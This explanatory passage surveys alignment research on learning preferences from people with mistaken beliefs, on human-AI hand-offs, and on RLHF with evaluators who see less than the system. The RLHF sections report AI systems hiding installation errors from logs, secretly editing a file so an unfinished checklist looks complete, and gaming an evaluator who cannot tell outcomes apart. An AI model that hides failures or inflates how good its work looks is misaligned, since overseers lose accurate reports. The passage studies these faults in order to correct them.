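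### Demonstrators with false beliefs

A learner with better sensors than its demonstrator can also misjudge what people want. Suppose a robot senses that a pipe is hot and assumes the demonstrator knew this too. If the demonstrator reaches across the pipe, the robot's best explanation is that people don't mind being burned. To avoid this conclusion, the robot has to infer what the person believed as well as what they wanted.

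*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people choosing where to eat. Its model of choice resembles the one used in constraint inference, except that people judge the benefit of each action from their own beliefs. Given the route a person took, the program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation.

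In one example, someone takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian café. The person may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed. The route is evidence of a taste for noodles if the person believed the shop was open, but gives no information about noodles if the person knew it was closed. Human judges who saw the same routes offered the same kinds of explanation. A few observed actions are often not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the program keeps several and assigns each a probability.

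People can also be wrong about how the world responds to their actions, like a driver who skids after underestimating the ice. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), an algorithm first observes people on tasks whose goals it already knows, and works out what they must expect their actions to do. It then uses those expectations to infer their goals on new tasks. The model of the person is

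π(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), with *Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)],

where *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next state, and the average runs over the next states that the person expects, which may not be the ones that follow in reality.

Behaviour on one known task is not enough to identify what a person expects their actions to do, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behaviour. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or assume that the person's expectations are fairly close to the truth. In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong reward from misguided demonstrations, but inferred an accurate one when it used the learned expectations. In a study with 12 people playing a lunar-landing game, the learned expectations explained the players' actions better than the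 game's real physics did. The program could then help by inferring where a player expected to go and choosing controls that went there.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu and Schrater, 2018) covers agents with both mistaken assumptions and incomplete observations, which is closer to the hot pipe problem. The method recovered both the reward and the internal model of simulated animals that foraged badly because they misunderstood the task. It fits parameters chosen in advance, so it can detect only the kinds of mistake the researchers included.

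Engineers could measure *n* by starting with known goals. They could ask demonstrators to avoid anything warm, heat 20 pipes to a harmless temperature, and count how many the demonstrators avoid. If the demonstrators avoid none, *n* is probably below 14%, because a demonstrator who noticed more than 14% of warm pipes would miss all 20 less than 5% of the time. Engineers can only run this test for hazards they have thought of.

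### When each can see what the other misses

A person and a machine that miss different hazards can protect each other. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) returns to the example of a car trained without ambulances and pairs it with a human driver who is unsafe near large trucks. Unlike in the team's earlier study, the car's sensors can register an ambulance, but the car learned to ignore that feature because it never mattered in the simulator. The researchers want a rule that decides who should drive at each moment.

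The method uses two sets of data with opposite gaps. The simulator includes trucks, and the car's policy is optimal there. The human demonstrations include ambulances but few trucks. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a simple clone of the human on the demonstrations, and find which features it needs beyond those the car already uses. These are the features the car may have been wrong to ignore.
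2. In the simulator, compare the car's action with the one the clone predicts for the human. If the human's action would be much worse, label the situation a human blind spot.
3. In the demonstrations, find situations where the car would have acted differently from the human. If one of the ignored features is present, label the situation a blind spot of the car. Otherwise treat the difference as a human error.
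4. Train one classifier on each set of labels, and let the car drive unless its estimated risk is higher than the human's.

The classifiers also require the frequency of each kind of blind spot on real roads. Let *a* be the share of situations in which only the car is unsafe, *h* the share in which only the human is, and *b* the share in which either could drive. The researchers assume that human blind spots make up *h*/(*h* + *b*) of the simulator data and the car's make up *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the demonstrations. If both fractions are 25%, then *a* = 20%, *h* = 20% and *b* = 60%. These add up to 100% only because the method assumes that the human and the car never share a blind spot.

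In a simulated highway and a fruit-catching game, the learned rule earned almost as much reward as the best possible hand-off rule, and more than either driver alone. The humans in these experiments were programs. Selecting features was essential. The simulator had green trees and the test roads had red ones, and a version that used every feature treated the red trees as a sign of danger to the car. Because red trees were everywhere, it always let the human drive.

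The rule would do badly where both drivers are unsafe, as they might be on black ice under snow. If the estimated risk were 80% for the car and 70% for the human, the rule would hand control to the human, when it would be better to stop. *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (2023) includes such a case. A program called the manager chose between a simulated human driver, who could be hindered by darkness, and an automated driver whose input the researchers had partly masked. The manager could avoid failure if only one driver was impaired, but not if both were. In a follow-up, *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024), the drivers had different weaknesses, and the manager learned to switch between them instead of always choosing the one with the better record.

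People and current AI systems catch different mistakes. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents ran experiments at an X-ray facility under human supervision. The agents tended to find faults in code and logs, while the human more often noticed results that made no physical sense. In three experiments, 8% to 18% of all corrections came from the human catching an error they had not made.

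Knowing whom to trust in each case is harder. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is lying or a planned action is unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always trusted whichever was right would therefore have answered 78% of the questions correctly. Both were wrong on the other 22%.

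The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best rule for each, combining two sources' answers was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better source alone. The rules relied mainly on confidence, which was a weak guide to which source was right. Confidence is also a weak guide when a driver has a blind spot, because a person who can't sense a hazard has no reason to feel unsure.

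### Judges who see less than the system they rate

People also teach AI systems by judging what they do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system trains on a reward learned from people's comparisons, by the method described earlier. The evaluators may see much less than the system does. For example, a software assistant can run hundreds of commands while its user reads only a summary.

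Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the consequences. Let ξ be everything that happened in an attempt, *G*(ξ) its true value to the evaluator, and *o* what the evaluator observed. From *o* the evaluator forms a belief *B*(ξ′ | *o*) about what might have happened, and rates the attempt by its expected value under that belief:

*G*_obs(ξ) = Σ *B*(ξ′ | *o*) *G*(ξ′).

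Ordinary RLHF takes these ratings as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise *G*_obs, or how good its work looks. The evaluator's overestimate and underestimate of an attempt are

*E*⁺ = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*) and *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*_obs).

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and the average overestimate of its value is larger. It shows *overjustification* if it is actually worse than the best policy and the average underestimate of its value is smaller. Such a policy sacrifices value to make a good impression. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

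They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best is not truly best or vice versa, then the one that looks best must have at least one of these faults. On average, a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus *E*⁺ minus *E*⁻. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best one but a lower true value, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger, which requires a higher *E*⁺, a lower *E*⁻, or both.

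The main example is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package, CUDA. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed installation loses 5. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts another point. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver, the assistant either stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or hid a failed CUDA installation, for a total of −5.

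Suppose the second installation works half the time, and the evaluator considers the two explanations of a short log equally likely. The evaluator then rates a short log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| Policy | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

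RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, the assistant would learn to report failures instead if the evaluator thought a short log was more than 83% likely to conceal one.

Suspicion can also cause problems, however. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure rates that honest choice at −4.4, but rates trying the installation and logging the likely failure at −2.5, so the assistant learns to try the installation. This is overjustification, because the assistant takes a worse action to avoid looking dishonest.

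### Correcting for what the judge believed

If developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could account for it when interpreting the ratings. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four small cases, all of which ordinary RLHF got wrong. The corrected version found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so developers could not tell from the ratings how much the evaluator valued each kind of success. The theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

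This correction requires a probability for every possible history, which no real evaluator could supply. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs by features instead. Their example is a 2017 RLHF experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the approval as approval of grasping.

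Lang and Forré show that ratings fully determine an evaluator's values if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If evaluators watching videos of a robot near hot pipes never believe that anything is hot, their ratings can't reveal how much they care about burns. Showing them some thermal images would help. The paper is theoretical, and its proposal to have large AI models represent evaluators' beliefs had not yet been tried.

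Another approach is to correct evaluators' beliefs about the system. Lang and colleagues note that ratings would be accurate on average if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly. A short log would not reassure someone who knew that the assistant always hid its failures. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that showing raters a single video of an AI agent's behaviour significantly changed their preferences. The paper recommends showing raters typical examples from the current version of the system, because a flattering selection would manipulate them.

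Other experiments have produced the faults that the theory predicts. Lang and Forré cite two from 2024 with simulated evaluators. In one, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to go to the ghost. In the other, a language model secretly edited a file so that an unfinished checklist looked complete. The same year, Wen and colleagues tested human evaluators on question answering and programming. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), the evaluators perceived a 9.4-point improvement after RLHF, while the true score fell by 1.8. Those evaluators had too little time or expertise, which can hide a mistake as effectively as a missing sensor.

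Help from AI can give evaluators the AI's blind spots, though it might also make up for what they lack. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with a reason for each. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, these raters' accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people without help. In a second form of help, Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller ones. Accuracy on Gemini's own mistakes was 21.8% with this help and 36.2% without it. On a set of unsafe plans for AI agents, unaided raters were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the two assisted groups. These comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused the differences. Shi and colleagues recommend testing help that gives raters evidence without the AI's verdict, which led people to rely on AI more appropriately in an earlier study of fact-checking.
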